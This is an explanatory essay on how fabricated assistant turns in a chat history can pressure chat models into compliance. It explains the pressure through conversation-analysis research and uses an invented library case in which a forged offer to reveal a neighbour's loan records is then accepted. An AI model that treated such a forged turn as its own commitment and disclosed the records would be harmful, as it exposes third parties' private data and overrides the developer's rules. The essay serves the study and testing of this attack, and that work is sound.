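# How learned norms of human turn-taking create compliance pressure in dialogue models

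## What happens when a chat history contains an offer the model never made?

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are language models that write the assistant's side of a conversation. Before each reply, the model receives the conversation so far, and the program that sends it can usually alter it first, including the parts labelled as the assistant's. A developer can therefore send a history in which the assistant has offered something and the user has said yes, though the model never made the offer. In experiments at Microsoft, Russinovich and Salem (2025, *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*) found that models given such a history sometimes deliver what they would have refused if the user had asked directly. One possible explanation comes from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk turn by turn.

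### One string, with labels

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, describes a chat, with its speakers and messages, as "still just a sequence of tokens".

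The chat template is a fixed format that converts a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), into one string with markers for who is speaking. System messages carry standing instructions, and tool messages carry the output of programs that the model has called. Formats can differ even between models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of markers around each user message and leaves the assistant's text unlabeled, while Zephyr-7B labels every speaker. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

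Mechanically, the assistant's words are whatever text follows the marker that opens an assistant message. The template usually adds this marker at the end of the string, and the model continues from there. If the programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The model also has no separate record of what it wrote earlier. Many interfaces are stateless, which means the client (the program that sends the user's messages to the model) resends the whole conversation with each new message. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless" and shows how to supply the earlier lines of a knock-knock joke as alternating user and assistant messages. Claude's interface works the same way by default, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that "earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude". Both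 companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, though Anthropic's option is still in beta.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines the assistant role as text "sampled from the language model", but adds that developers may send assistant messages that the assistant never generated. The role is therefore a label that the sender attaches, and the template doesn't mark whether it is true. A fabricated turn is a complete earlier message that carries the assistant's label although the model did not produce it. It has the same markers as a genuine turn, so any clue to the difference must be in the wording.

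People using a chat app can normally write only the user's messages. The app's developer controls the rest of the chat history, including the model's messages, and so does anyone who runs an open model at home.

### Where refusals come from

A model learns to play the assistant in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, some of it conversation. The resulting base model will continue almost any text but does not reliably answer requests.

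Models learn the habit during instruction tuning, when developers train the base model further on chat-format conversations in which the assistant does what the user asked. Developers can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies; preference optimisation, which makes the better of two replies more probable; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked 30 open models through these stages, using 741 saved versions from their training histories.

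Safety tuning is the part of training after pretraining that teaches a model what to refuse and how. It can use the same methods as the rest of that training, with examples in which the right reply is a refusal. Providers may put separate filters around the model, but the model generates its own refusals the same way it generates any other reply. Training makes a refusal likely after certain requests, but its probability depends on all the earlier text, so a change in the chat history can make a refusal more or less likely.

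### The library assistant

Suppose a public library's website has a chat model that can look up loans, so patrons can ask what they have borrowed and when it is due. The library's instructions forbid the model to tell anyone what another patron has borrowed. A user asks what their neighbour has borrowed this year. The model declines, explains that loan records are private, and perhaps offers to check the user's own account.

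In this case, the assistant and the rule stay the same, but the history changes. The user asks about opening hours. A fabricated assistant turn gives the hours and offers to bring up the neighbour's borrowing record as well. The user replies "yes, please". The template then opens a new assistant message, which the model has to write.

Under OpenAI's intended design, the fabricated offer should make no difference. In the October 2025 text of the Model Spec (updated in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*), developers' instructions outrank users' instructions, and assistant messages carry no authority. The library counts as a developer because OpenAI reserves the system role for itself. Its privacy rule therefore overrides the user's "yes, please", and the offer does not authorize disclosure. OpenAI adds that the assistant should not let "its own previous messages" influence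 how it interprets higher-level principles, but concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Compliance pressure as a number

Compliance pressure is the rise in the probability that a model complies when the same request comes after a given conversational history instead of alone. Write p₀ for the probability of compliance with the request alone and p₁ for the probability after the history. Then:

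compliance pressure = p₁ − p₀

In an invented example, testers put the direct request to the library assistant 100 times, and it discloses the record 4 times. In another 100 runs with the fabricated offer, the assistant discloses the record 30 times. The compliance pressure is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, or 26 percentage points.

Testers can also make the comparison in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. With the same invented numbers, the odds of disclosure are 4/96, or about 0.042, for the direct request and 30/70, or about 0.43, after the offer. The second figure is about 10.3 times the first. The natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.33, is the log-odds ratio:

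log-odds ratio = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

On both scales zero means that the history made no difference, and a negative value means that it made the model more guarded.

The second scale is useful because differences in probability get compressed near 0 and 1. Huang and Cai encountered this problem when they measured how far a user's opinion moves a model away from an earlier answer. Questions on which the model almost never or almost always changed its answer looked insensitive to pressure on the probability scale because there was little room to move, so they compared questions in log-odds.

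The choice of scale can even reverse a ranking. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models on an old persuasion technique, in which someone makes an excessive request, is refused, and then asks for less. Each model received the same small request twice, once with no earlier request and once after it had refused a larger version. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and from 3.7% to 17.3% on Claude Opus 4.8. The effect is much larger on Opus 5 in percentage points (36.5 against 13.7), but larger on Opus 4.8 in odds, which by these percentages grew about 5.4-fold, compared with 4.6-fold on Opus 5. A library that wants to know how many records will leak should use percentage points. Someone who wants to know how strongly a history influences a model has better reason to use the odds, although the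 log-odds ratio has no finite value when a model complies in none of the trials or in all of them.

Jordan's refusals were genuine, so the figures aren't evidence about fabricated offers, but the same design can be used to test such offers. A history can reduce compliance, as it did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% after the refused larger request. Compliance also dropped on all nine models, by 17.8 points in the pooled estimate, when the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. If something similar holds for the library assistant, the exchange about opening hours would by itself make disclosure less likely, and p₁ − p₀ would understate the offer's effect. Testers would want a third version, in which the fabricated turn gives the opening hours and offers nothing.

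Testers also need to decide what counts as "the same request" in both versions. Jordan's final message was identical in every condition, but "yes, please" only requests something when it follows an offer. Testers can end both versions with the same full sentence, such as a request to see the neighbour's loans. Or they can let the wording differ and count disclosure of the record as compliance in both versions. The first method is cleaner, but the second is closer to how people accept offers.

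### A fabricated turn is not a prefill

A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's current reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic illustrates it with a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant. The developer starts the assistant's answer with "The answer is (" and the model supplies the letter C. In the library case, a prefill might read "Your neighbour has borrowed the following books:", and the model would continue from there.

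In the string the model receives, a fabricated turn differs from a prefill in where the assistant's message ends. A fabricated turn is complete. The user's message follows it, the template opens a new assistant message, and the model chooses its own first word, which could be "Sorry". A prefill leaves the last message open, so the model starts in the middle of a sentence that already complies. Its tendency to finish that sentence can be explained without a theory of offers and acceptances. Fabricated turns are therefore a better test of an explanation from conversation analysis, because the user has accepted an offer and a new turn is due.

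Researchers sometimes use "prefill" both for the start of a reply that the model must continue and for a complete earlier answer that the model never wrote. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) does this, and also uses the word for tampering with a model's reasoning. The researchers asked models harmless questions, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games, and inserted assistant text arguing for the option that the model does not normally pick. In one version, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the reply and cut it off mid-sentence. In another, they wrote a whole earlier answer, after which the user asked for one final choice.

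The interfaces also treat prefills differently from earlier assistant messages. Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. On newer models, a request that ends with a prefill returns an error, but developers can still write the earlier assistant messages.

### Ordinary reasons to edit a history

Most people who write an assistant's lines for it have legitimate reasons. A developer who wants replies in a particular format can put a few sample exchanges at the start of the conversation, which is called few-shot prompting. Mozilla's *Adding context with initial and ongoing prompt inputs*, a guide for web developers, has an example in which the developer writes the assistant's opening greeting in pirate dialect to set the tone. The same mechanism restores a saved conversation after the user reloads the page, so the model receives restored and invented chats in the same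 way.

Long conversations need editing too. Programs shorten them by replacing old turns with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic now rejects certain edited histories on its newest models, mainly to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. The check applies only when the client sends back a "thinking block", an encrypted record of the reasoning behind an earlier reply. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's announcement of the restriction, acknowledges that changing earlier context has legitimate uses.

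Safety research also relies on assistant messages that the model did not write. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict so that every version of every model would face pressure on the same answer. Wang and colleagues describe evaluators who give a model a history of misbehaviour to see whether it continues. A blanket ban on such messages would rule out both these methods and the pirate greeting.

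### The turn-taking hypothesis

The turn-taking hypothesis is that language models have learned from human conversation that people usually carry out an offer once it is accepted. If so, a fabricated offer followed by "yes, please" (an "adjacency pair" in conversation analysis) makes the model more likely to comply, because delivery is the usual next step.

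## What are adjacency pairs and the preference for agreement?

The turn-taking hypothesis depends on two older findings about human conversation, that some turns call for a particular kind of reply and that people don't treat all possible replies as equal. Both come from conversation analysts, who record ordinary conversations, transcribe them in detail, including breaths and pauses, and look for patterns that the speakers themselves act on.

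### Who speaks next

In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson set out to explain several facts about recorded talk. Usually one person speaks at a time. Overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap, even though nobody decides beforehand who will speak, for how long or about what.

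Their explanation is a short set of rules that apply whenever a speaker's turn could be finished, such as at the end of a sentence or sometimes of a single word. If the speaker has picked someone to go next, for instance by asking that person a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the same rules apply at the next possible ending.

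In a transcript from Sacks and colleagues, Sara asks Ben if he wants some of what she is offering, and he says yes. She then asks Bill, who says no. With each offer, Sara selects who must speak next. Sacks and colleagues note that conversations rarely end just after one speaker has selected another, so this one was unlikely to end between Sara's question and Bill's answer.

### What the first turn makes due

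These rules determine who must speak, but not what that person should say. *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks's 1973 study of how conversations end, had described a unit that also narrows down the reply, the adjacency pair. It consists of two consecutive turns by different speakers. The order is fixed and the types match, so a question goes with an answer, a greeting with a greeting, and an offer with an acceptance or a refusal. The opening turn is called the first pair part and the reply is called the second pair part. Once someone has produced a recognisable first pair part, that person should stop, and another speaker should produce a second pair part of the matching type.

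Conversation analysts call the resulting expectation conditional relevance. People don't notice most of what goes unsaid in a conversation, but after an invitation they expect an acceptance or a refusal. If neither comes, they notice that the answer is missing and know that the person invited was supposed to give it.

Schegloff and Sacks give an example from a story told by a speaker they recorded. A man was visiting professors in San Francisco, who booked and paid for his room. On the phone, he asked them to book one for his parents too. There was "a deep silence" at the other end, and he added that his parents would pay for themselves, although nobody had refused. He heard the silence as theirs because they owed him an answer, but by continuing to talk he turned it into a pause in his own turn.

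An adjacency pair also makes the next turn the place for an answer. Without a fixed place, each new turn can lead somewhere else and the answer may never come. The next turn also lets the first speaker check whether the other person has understood.

An utterance's position can determine what action it performs. Schegloff and Sacks point out that a sentence has to follow a question to be an answer, whatever its wording. Similarly, "yes, please" accepts the library assistant's offer because it comes after it. In the fabricated history, the offer is the first pair part and the user's "yes, please" is the second, so the pair is already complete when the model's turn comes. Any duty to deliver must therefore come from what an acceptance sets up. If the user instead asks directly for the neighbour's loans, the request is a first pair part and the model is expected to provide the second.

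### Preference is not a wish

Acceptance and refusal both complete an offer, but conversation analysts call the response that furthers the first speaker's action preferred and the one that blocks it dispreferred. *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017), a review of more than 45 years of research, stresses that these terms describe public conduct and not private desires. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) gives the example of someone who feels obliged to offer the last of their chocolates while hoping that the other person won't take it.

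The preference for agreement shows in how people build their replies. Sacks (1987), as summarised by Pillet-Shore, noticed that speakers who agree when answering a yes-or-no question tend to do so at once, while speakers who disagree put it off. One speaker, asked about coming down early, starts with "Well", mentions having a lot to do, says "I don't know", and only then says it probably won't be very early. Sacks described two preferences here, one for contiguity (keeping the answer next to the question) and one for agreement.

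The person asking often makes agreement easier by revising the question after a silence. In another of Sacks's examples, someone asks "Can you walk?", hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and then asks if it would be too hard. A reply that would have disagreed with the first question now agrees with the second. Similarly, a speaker asks whether a place has a good cook, waits 1.7 seconds, and suggests "Nothing special?" The other person says "No", which agrees with the revised question, so an agreeing answer doesn't have to be "yes".

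Pomerantz (1984) found the same asymmetry when people evaluate things. If one speaker says that it is a beautiful day, the other normally gives an opinion too, and agreement tends to come promptly and disagreement late. But she also found cases where disagreement is preferred. In one, a woman says that she was never a great bridge player, and her friend replies, "Well I think you've always been real good". Agreeing would have meant joining in the criticism. Accepting a compliment supports the person who gives it but can also amount to praising oneself. Pillet-Shore explains that people often avoid this conflict by just saying thank you.

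### One invitation accepted, another declined

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reprints two invitations from a single telephone call that conversation analysts have used to illustrate preference since at least 1979. In one, Rose asks Bea, "Why don't you come and see me sometimes?" Bea starts her reply before Rose has finished the last word, and says only that she would like to.

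Rose's other invitation is for that same morning, with a cup of coffee. Bea declines, and her reply has several parts that the acceptance lacks:

| Part | What Bea does | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Breathes and half laughs before her first word | Puts off the refusal |
| Preface | Says "Well" | Warns that the reply won't be straightforward |
| Appreciation | Calls the invitation "awfully sweet" | Thanks Rose before turning her down |
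| Mitigation | Says "I don't think I can make it" | Softens the refusal and presents it as inability |
| Account | Explains that she has an ad in the paper and must stay near the phone | Gives a reason that is nobody's fault |

Bea never says "no". In her account she blames circumstances, as people typically do, because saying she didn't want to come would have been a more direct slight. The call predates mobile phones, so running an ad in the paper really did mean staying at home. When she accepts, she gives no reason, and giving one would have sounded odd.

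People also try to prevent refusals. In a call that Pillet-Shore reproduces, Nelson asks Clara what she is doing, she says "Not much", and only then does he suggest a drink. Her reply is a go-ahead for the invitation he seems to be leading up to. If she had said that she was studying for an exam, he could have dropped the idea without being turned down. In another call, Donny tells Marcia that his car has stalled and that he has to open up the bank, but he never quite asks for help. Marcia refuses anyway, saying that she would help, except that she has to leave in about five minutes.

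### How often people refuse, and what they say

Showing how common these patterns are takes more than a few well-chosen transcripts. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) examined about 41 hours of video of 363 people cooking, eating, doing housework or just talking. The recordings cover eight languages: Cha'palaa (spoken in Ecuador), English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha (northern Australia), Polish, Russian and Siwu (Ghana).

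The researchers recorded 1,100 occasions on which someone sought immediate help, about one every 2.3 minutes. Most were small matters such as passing a knife. The researchers counted unspoken signals as well as requests, so someone visibly struggling to reach a light switch could be included. Among cases with a clear outcome that fitted one of the three main categories, people complied 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the person 108 times. Averaged across the languages, people complied about seven times as often as they refused and six times as often as they ignored the person. Whether the people were relatives made no detectable difference.

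In most of the languages, people usually complied by handing over the knife without a word. People who complied hardly ever explained why. Nearly all refusals were spoken, and most came with a reason. Of the 90 refusals, 57 consisted only of a reason, such as being busy, 10 combined a reason with "no", and 6 were a bare "no". The other 17 took different forms, such as telling the other person to get their own knife or pulling the object away.

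The library assistant's direct refusal, which explains that loan records are private, has the same basic structure as most of these human refusals. This is consistent with models learning conversational form from people, but a developer could also have trained the model to give reasons.

Responses varied somewhat across cultures. English and Italian speakers were more likely than others to say something like "sure" before helping. Rossi and colleagues connect this with how often these speakers phrase requests as questions, because "Can you bring me a knife?" calls for an answer as well as help. The odds that Murrinhpatha speakers would ignore signals for help were about three times the cross-language average. Joe Blythe, one of the researchers, speculates that ignoring them may be a local way of coping with persistent demands for goods and services.

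The researchers found no significant cultural difference in how often people gave reasons for refusing. But refusals were so rare that this is limited evidence of a universal norm. The sample has only six refusals from Murrinhpatha speakers and seven from Cha'palaa speakers, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. Far more data support the finding that people comply at a high rate.

### A refusal can be quick and an acceptance slow

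Conversation analysts long held that refusals come late, and a study of ten languages by Stivers and colleagues (2009) seemed to support them. Bögels and colleagues report that, in this study, answers that confirmed what a question suggested came faster on average than answers that did not, and that the difference was significant in seven of the languages. Kendrick and Torreira cite a sample of 219 yes-or-no questions from the same study, in which the average gap was about 75 milliseconds (ms) before a "yes" and 400 ms before a "no". But a few very long pauses can raise an average even if most refusals are prompt.

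To study the whole distribution of responses, Kendrick and Torreira took 185 recorded telephone calls and analysed 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions. They counted any reply containing an acceptance as preferred, which gave 123 acceptances. They counted the other 72 as refusals, including those in which the speaker suggested something else without saying no.

The most common gap before the first word was about 250 ms for both acceptances and refusals. The two clearly separated only at gaps of about 700 ms or more, which preceded 25% of refusals and 8.9% of acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira's percentages work out at about 18 refusals and 11 acceptances among these very late replies. A very late reply was therefore more likely to be a refusal, but 11 acceptances are too many to support their claim that such replies are refusals "with very few exceptions".

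The result also depends on what counts as the start of the reply. Speakers who were about to refuse often breathed in first, sometimes while the other person was still talking, so their first audible sound tended to come slightly earlier than in acceptances. They also used more openers such as "well", which started 29.2% of refusals and only 4.9% of acceptances. When the delay is measured to the start of the sentence itself, after any "well" or "um", the most common delay was about 600 ms for refusals and 300 ms for acceptances. In Bea's reply to the coffee invitation, her first sound came after 151 ms, but the sentence after "Well" did not begin until 767 ms.

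Kendrick and Torreira then separated what a reply does from how the speaker puts it. A speaker can accept or refuse, and can do either plainly or in the hedged way that is typical of refusals. They found all four combinations:

| | Plain format | Hedged or softened format |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 87 replies, most often after about 275 ms | 36 replies, most often after about 500 ms |
| Refusal | 18 replies, most often about 50 ms before the other speaker finished | 54 replies, most often after about 325 ms |

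The timing of a reply was more closely related to its format than to whether it was a yes or a no. About three-quarters of replies that started after 150 to 300 ms were plain, compared with 15% of those that started after 600 ms. For example, when Emma proposes to come and help Margy later than Margy had wanted, Margy waits a full second, says "Well", pauses again and says "Okay". Emma immediately asks if the work has to be done now, treating the acceptance as not quite good enough.

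A plain refusal can be polite. For example, when Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as "a small recompense" for a favour, Joy refuses before Leslie has finished. Hesitating might have suggested that she had done the favour for a reward. Counting apologetic phrases is therefore a poor way to count refusals, because it misses flat refusals like Joy's and may include replies that start with "well" but still deliver what the other person asked for.

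### What listeners expect

Listeners notice these patterns too. In experiments by Roberts and Francis (2013), which Kendrick and Torreira describe, people heard scripted requests that were accepted after pauses of different lengths, and rated how willing the second speaker sounded. The ratings barely changed for pauses between 200 and 700 ms, then dropped significantly between 700 and 800 ms, roughly the point at which refusals become more common in the telephone calls.

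These listeners gave their ratings after hearing the answer. Bögels and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 32 Dutch speakers to find out what people expect while the conversation is still going on. The participants heard 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from real telephone calls. After each one, the researchers had inserted a pause of 300 or 1,000 ms and then a "yes" or "no" taken from elsewhere in the recordings.

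The researchers looked for the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word starts and is stronger when the word fits badly with what came before. After the short pause, "no" produced a stronger N400 than "yes", as if the listeners had expected agreement. After the long pause, the difference disappeared. The long pause seems to have weakened the expectation of agreement without reversing it, although the researchers had thought that a late "yes" might become the surprising answer. The statistical support for the effect of the pause is moderate. The effect was significant in the time window the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.032), but not across the full second after the word started (p = 0.1).

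"No" also produced a later response, at around 600 ms, whatever the length of the pause. Bögels and colleagues think it reflects the extra work of processing a socially awkward answer. However, every refusal was a bare "no", without the explanation people normally add, so listeners may have been reacting to rudeness. "Yes" was also at least five times as frequent as "no" in the Dutch recordings, so the researchers could not exclude an effect of word frequency.

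In face-to-face conversation, there are earlier clues. Emmendorfer and Holler (2025), in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, showed 77 Dutch speakers an animated woman listening to a proposal, offer, invitation or request, and asked them to predict her answer before she spoke. When she just looked straight ahead, the median prediction was "maybe yes". A smile raised it to "definitely yes", while a wrinkled nose lowered it to "probably no". Looking away also made people expect a refusal. The experiment measured what onlookers predict, not whether real people who wrinkle their noses go on to refuse. A written chat normally has neither faces nor half-second pauses, so any signs of a coming refusal have to be in the words.

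### Offers and service desks

Most of this evidence is about requests, invitations and proposals, and it is less certain that the preference holds for offers. Kendrick and Torreira assume that acceptance is the preferred response to an offer, but they acknowledge that nobody had tested this systematically and that it may depend on what is offered. In Pillet-Shore's example, a guest may have good reason to decline the last piece of pie because the host offering it hasn't had any. This uncertainty matters less for the library assistant because the user has already accepted.

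The setting is a bigger problem. Rossi and colleagues studied small favours among people who knew each other, and deliberately left out institutional encounters, such as buying food in a campus cafeteria. A library help desk is also an institutional setting, and disclosing a neighbour's loans is a bigger favour than passing a knife. People also seem to refuse more often when asked to commit to something. In the telephone calls, 37% of replies were not acceptances, while in the video recordings people refused or ignored about 21% of the signals for help. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things. But Kendrick and Torreira likewise suggest that requests for a commitment are more open to rejection than requests for information. Neither study measured how often a clerk turns down a request that the rules forbid, or whether people treat such a refusal as dispreferred.

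## What does accepting an offer oblige the other speaker to do?

In the library exchange, the user accepts the offer and the model speaks third, after the agreement has taken place. Conversation's preference for agreement therefore doesn't explain why the model delivers on the fabricated offer.

### The third turn

In *Sequence organization* (2020), Kendrick, Brown and colleagues compared informal conversations in 12 languages. After a pair of turns is complete, the first speaker may add an "oh" or an "okay" to show that the answer was good enough, but this third turn is usually optional. They mention in a footnote that other analysts think some kinds of exchange need a third turn to close.

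Accepting an offer obliges the person who made it to carry it out. In an example from Pillet-Shore, Nina offers her nephew Charles a cup of coffee moments after he walks in, and he says that he would "absolutely love" one. His answer completes the pair of offer and response, but Nina still has to make the coffee. Clayman and Heritage (2014) reproduce a classification by Couper-Kuhlen that sorts such actions by who will act and who will benefit. In an offer, the speaker will act and the other person will benefit, while a request reverses these roles.

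"Yes, please" could, however, count as a request as well as an acceptance, because it asks the assistant to do something for the user's benefit. In that case it opens a new pair, the model's turn is the second pair part, and the preference for agreement applies to that turn. People sometimes treat one action as another. Bauer (2023), in *Pre-expansion (sequence)*, describes a salesperson who hands over a product when customers only ask whether the shop has it. Some analysts call the customers' question a preliminary to a request, while others object that the salesperson has treated it as the request itself.

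But calling "yes, please" a request can't explain compliance pressure, because the direct question about the neighbour's loans is a request too. The offer must add something else. For one thing, it saves the user from having to raise the matter. According to Pillet-Shore, people tend to delay and hedge requests for something of value, but to offer it promptly. The offer therefore makes the user's part easier, but this doesn't yet explain why the model should deliver what it offered.

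### An offer to tell

Schegloff's *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007) describes pre-sequences, short exchanges that people recognise as leading up to another exchange. For example, Nelson asks Clara "what are you doing" before inviting her for a drink. Terasaki's *Pre-announcement sequences in conversation* examines pre-announcements, which lead up to news. Donny's call to Marcia about his stalled car starts with one. He says "Guess what", she says "What", and he tells her about the car. Her "What" is a go-ahead, so he is then expected to tell her the news. If he had said nothing or talked about the weather instead, she would have wondered why.

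An offer to tell someone something can work in a similar way, which gives two readings of the fabricated exchange:

| Turn | Read as an offer | Read as a pre-announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant offers to bring up the record | First pair part | First pair part of the pre-sequence |
| The user says "yes, please" | Acceptance, which completes the pair | Go-ahead, which completes the pre-sequence |
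| The model's turn | Doing what the assistant offered | The telling, which opens the main exchange |

On both readings, the speaker who made the offer should now deliver what they offered. The second also explains why they should do so immediately. Many accepted offers and requests can be fulfilled later. In an example from Kendrick and colleagues, Mark tells Owen that he should bring his games console over sometime, and Owen says "I'll bring it over". Nobody expects him to produce the console in the next turn. Information, however, can be delivered by talking. A chat model delivers almost everything as text, so its next message is the natural place for whatever the assistant offered.

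The comparison is imperfect because Donny has news he wants to tell, while the library assistant is offering the user a service. A go-ahead also doesn't always produce the promised action straight away. In *Preliminaries to Preliminaries*, Schegloff (1980) collected about 35 cases in which someone announced a question, a favour or a piece of news, and found that something else quite often came first. A man calling a radio show says he would like to ask something, and the host says "Shoot". The caller first explains that he has lost his driving licence for six months, then asks whether a senator could help him get it back.

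Similarly, the library assistant could respond to "yes, please" by asking which neighbour the user means. Testers would be wrong to classify that question as either compliance or refusal, so they would need to let the conversation run for another turn.

### Why stopping short is noticeable

Conversation analysts use the term progressivity for the way people treat each piece of talk as the next step in something already under way. According to *Progressivity* (Hoey and Raymond, 2025), people notice when something comes between one step and the next, and they look for a reason.

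Stivers and Robinson (2006), in *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, studied about 260 questions that Americans asked in groups of three or more, at home, among friends and at the doctor's. The person asked gave an answer in about 85% of cases. "I don't know" also completes the question-response pair, but people often delayed and explained it, much as they do a refusal. Stivers and Robinson argue that this is because the reply closes the exchange without getting the questioner any further.

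Sometimes another person answered the question. At one family dinner, a mother asked "What're you doing Dad?" while the father leaned over the phone. After 0.7 seconds, their son said "He's listening". From such cases, Stivers and Robinson conclude that people care more about getting an answer than about getting it from the person they asked.

If the same holds for accepted offers, a refusal in the third turn is awkward because it stops something both speakers had started. This extrapolates from Stivers and Robinson, who studied only questions that sought information and left out requests for action, which they considered far more complicated. An accepted offer to look something up has features of both.

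### Commitment

Progressivity explains why Charles would notice if no coffee came, but not why he could fairly complain. The usual explanation for that is that Nina has committed herself.

*Social Actions, Social Commitments* (Clark, 2006) describes much of daily life as joint activities, in which people coordinate to reach what they take to be shared goals. Clark's earlier work (1996) treats an adjacency pair as a small joint project that one person proposes and the other takes up. Kendrick and colleagues draw on that earlier work when they trace conditional relevance to an obligation to play one's part in a joint action. On this account, when Charles accepts Nina's offer, he joins the project she proposed, and she is obliged to do her part by making the coffee.

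In *Joint commitment*, the philosopher Gilbert (2014) holds that people who are jointly committed have directed obligations and rights towards each other. A directed obligation is owed to a particular person. Nina owes the coffee to Charles, so he, unlike a neighbour who overheard the offer, has the standing to complain if she forgets it. Carassa and Colombetti, who relate their theory to Gilbert's, think emotions help people manage such obligations by showing how they feel about their own or the other person's conduct and by moving them to respond.

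A commitment can last much longer than a conversation. In one of Schegloff's telephone calls, Fred says he has a big favour to ask, and Laurie tells him to go ahead. He mentions a blouse she made a couple of weeks earlier and explains that his mother's buttonholer is broken. Before he can ask, Laurie reminds him that she had already said she would do the buttonholes. Fred says he hates to impose and asks if she is sure she has time, which gives her a chance to back out, but she doesn't. Both of them treat what she said weeks ago as still binding, unless she has a good reason to withdraw.

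People may hold machines to similar standards. Wallis (2023), in *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, searched transcripts of calls to automated travel-planning systems for swear words, on the assumption that callers swear to punish a system that behaves abnormally without accounting for it. Wallis discusses only two of the conversations in detail, so this is more an illustration than a test. A user's complaint also comes after the model's reply, so it can't be what made the model deliver.

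### Backing out

Research on refusals is only a partial guide to what people do when they withdraw an offer that someone has accepted. When Bea turned down Rose's coffee, she owed Rose an answer but had promised her nothing. If Nina finds the coffee jar empty after Charles has accepted her offer, she has to disappoint him about something she suggested. She would probably explain why, as studies show people do when they refuse. We can reasonably guess that she would also apologise for having offered and perhaps suggest tea.

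The speaker who made the offer can also avoid the obligation by correcting the other person's understanding of the offer. Kendrick and colleagues point out that the turn after an adjacency pair is a natural place to do this, since the reply has just revealed any misunderstanding. If the offer was worded vaguely enough, the library assistant could say that it meant the user's own loans. The user might then reply, "Oh, you mean mine". Schegloff's *Presequences and indirection* describes this kind of correction, in which someone realises from the third turn that they misunderstood the first, and corrects the misunderstanding in the fourth.

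But a fabricated offer that names the neighbour's record rules that out. To refuse, the model has to contradict a message that appears under its own label.

### An offer that nobody made

A commitment binds the person who made it, and nobody made the one in the fabricated exchange. Suppose a librarian finds a forged note, apparently in their own handwriting, that promises to show a patron a neighbour's loans. The librarian doesn't owe the patron anything, but might still explain what happened and apologise if the patron believed the note in good faith. If the patron forged it, there is nobody to apologise to. Chat histories vary in the same way. The app's developer may have written the offer and an innocent user accepted it, or one person may have written both sides, and the model could receive exactly the same string in both cases.

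What the offer contains is also a problem. The loan record isn't the assistant's to give away, and the neighbour, whose privacy is at stake, has agreed to nothing. One could hold that an offer like this creates no obligation at all. One could also hold that it creates an obligation that the duty to the neighbour outweighs. Both views tell the assistant to refuse, but they call for different refusals. If there was never an obligation, the assistant only has to correct a mistake. If there was one, it owes the user something for letting them down. The first view gets more plausible as the act gets worse, since someone who drops out of a burglary hardly owes the other burglars an apology. (The other burglars may well complain anyway.)

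Commitment therefore gives the model no good reason to disclose the record. It could still help explain why a model discloses it, if the model continues the conversation as someone who really had made the offer would. But this explanation works only if people's writing reflects the norm, and conversation analysts don't define norms by how often people follow them. Kendrick and colleagues write that the adjacency pair "is not, in the first instance, a statistical or probabilistic phenomenon". For example, a person who ignores a greeting has broken a norm even if people ignore greetings every day.

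Their study doesn't give the missing frequencies either. For most of the patterns they looked for, they required three clear examples per language, which is enough to show that a pattern exists but not that it is common. They found exchanges that lead up to a specific action, as pre-offers do, in 11 of the 12 languages. That doesn't show how often an accepted offer leads to delivery, which matters more for a model that learns from text.

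### What the hypothesis predicts

If models have learned that people carry out accepted offers, the effect of a fabricated offer should depend on details of the exchange, such as how soon the acceptance follows. A "yes" straight after the offer should create more compliance pressure than one several turns later, because people usually accept at once and the topic is more likely to have changed with each further turn. A test of this should use the same wording for both acceptances and include which offer is being accepted, since a bare "yes" several turns later would seem to refer to the most recent topic.

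The talk in between should also matter. In another of Schegloff's recordings, Vic, who looks after an apartment building, tells James that he wants a favour. He asks for it only 26 lines of transcript later, after they have gone back over who cleaned up some broken glass and why Vic left his pail in James's hallway. The favour is to get the pail back, so most of this talk prepares the request. By the same logic, a question about which neighbour the user means should keep the library assistant's offer open, while the same amount of talk about parking should weaken it.

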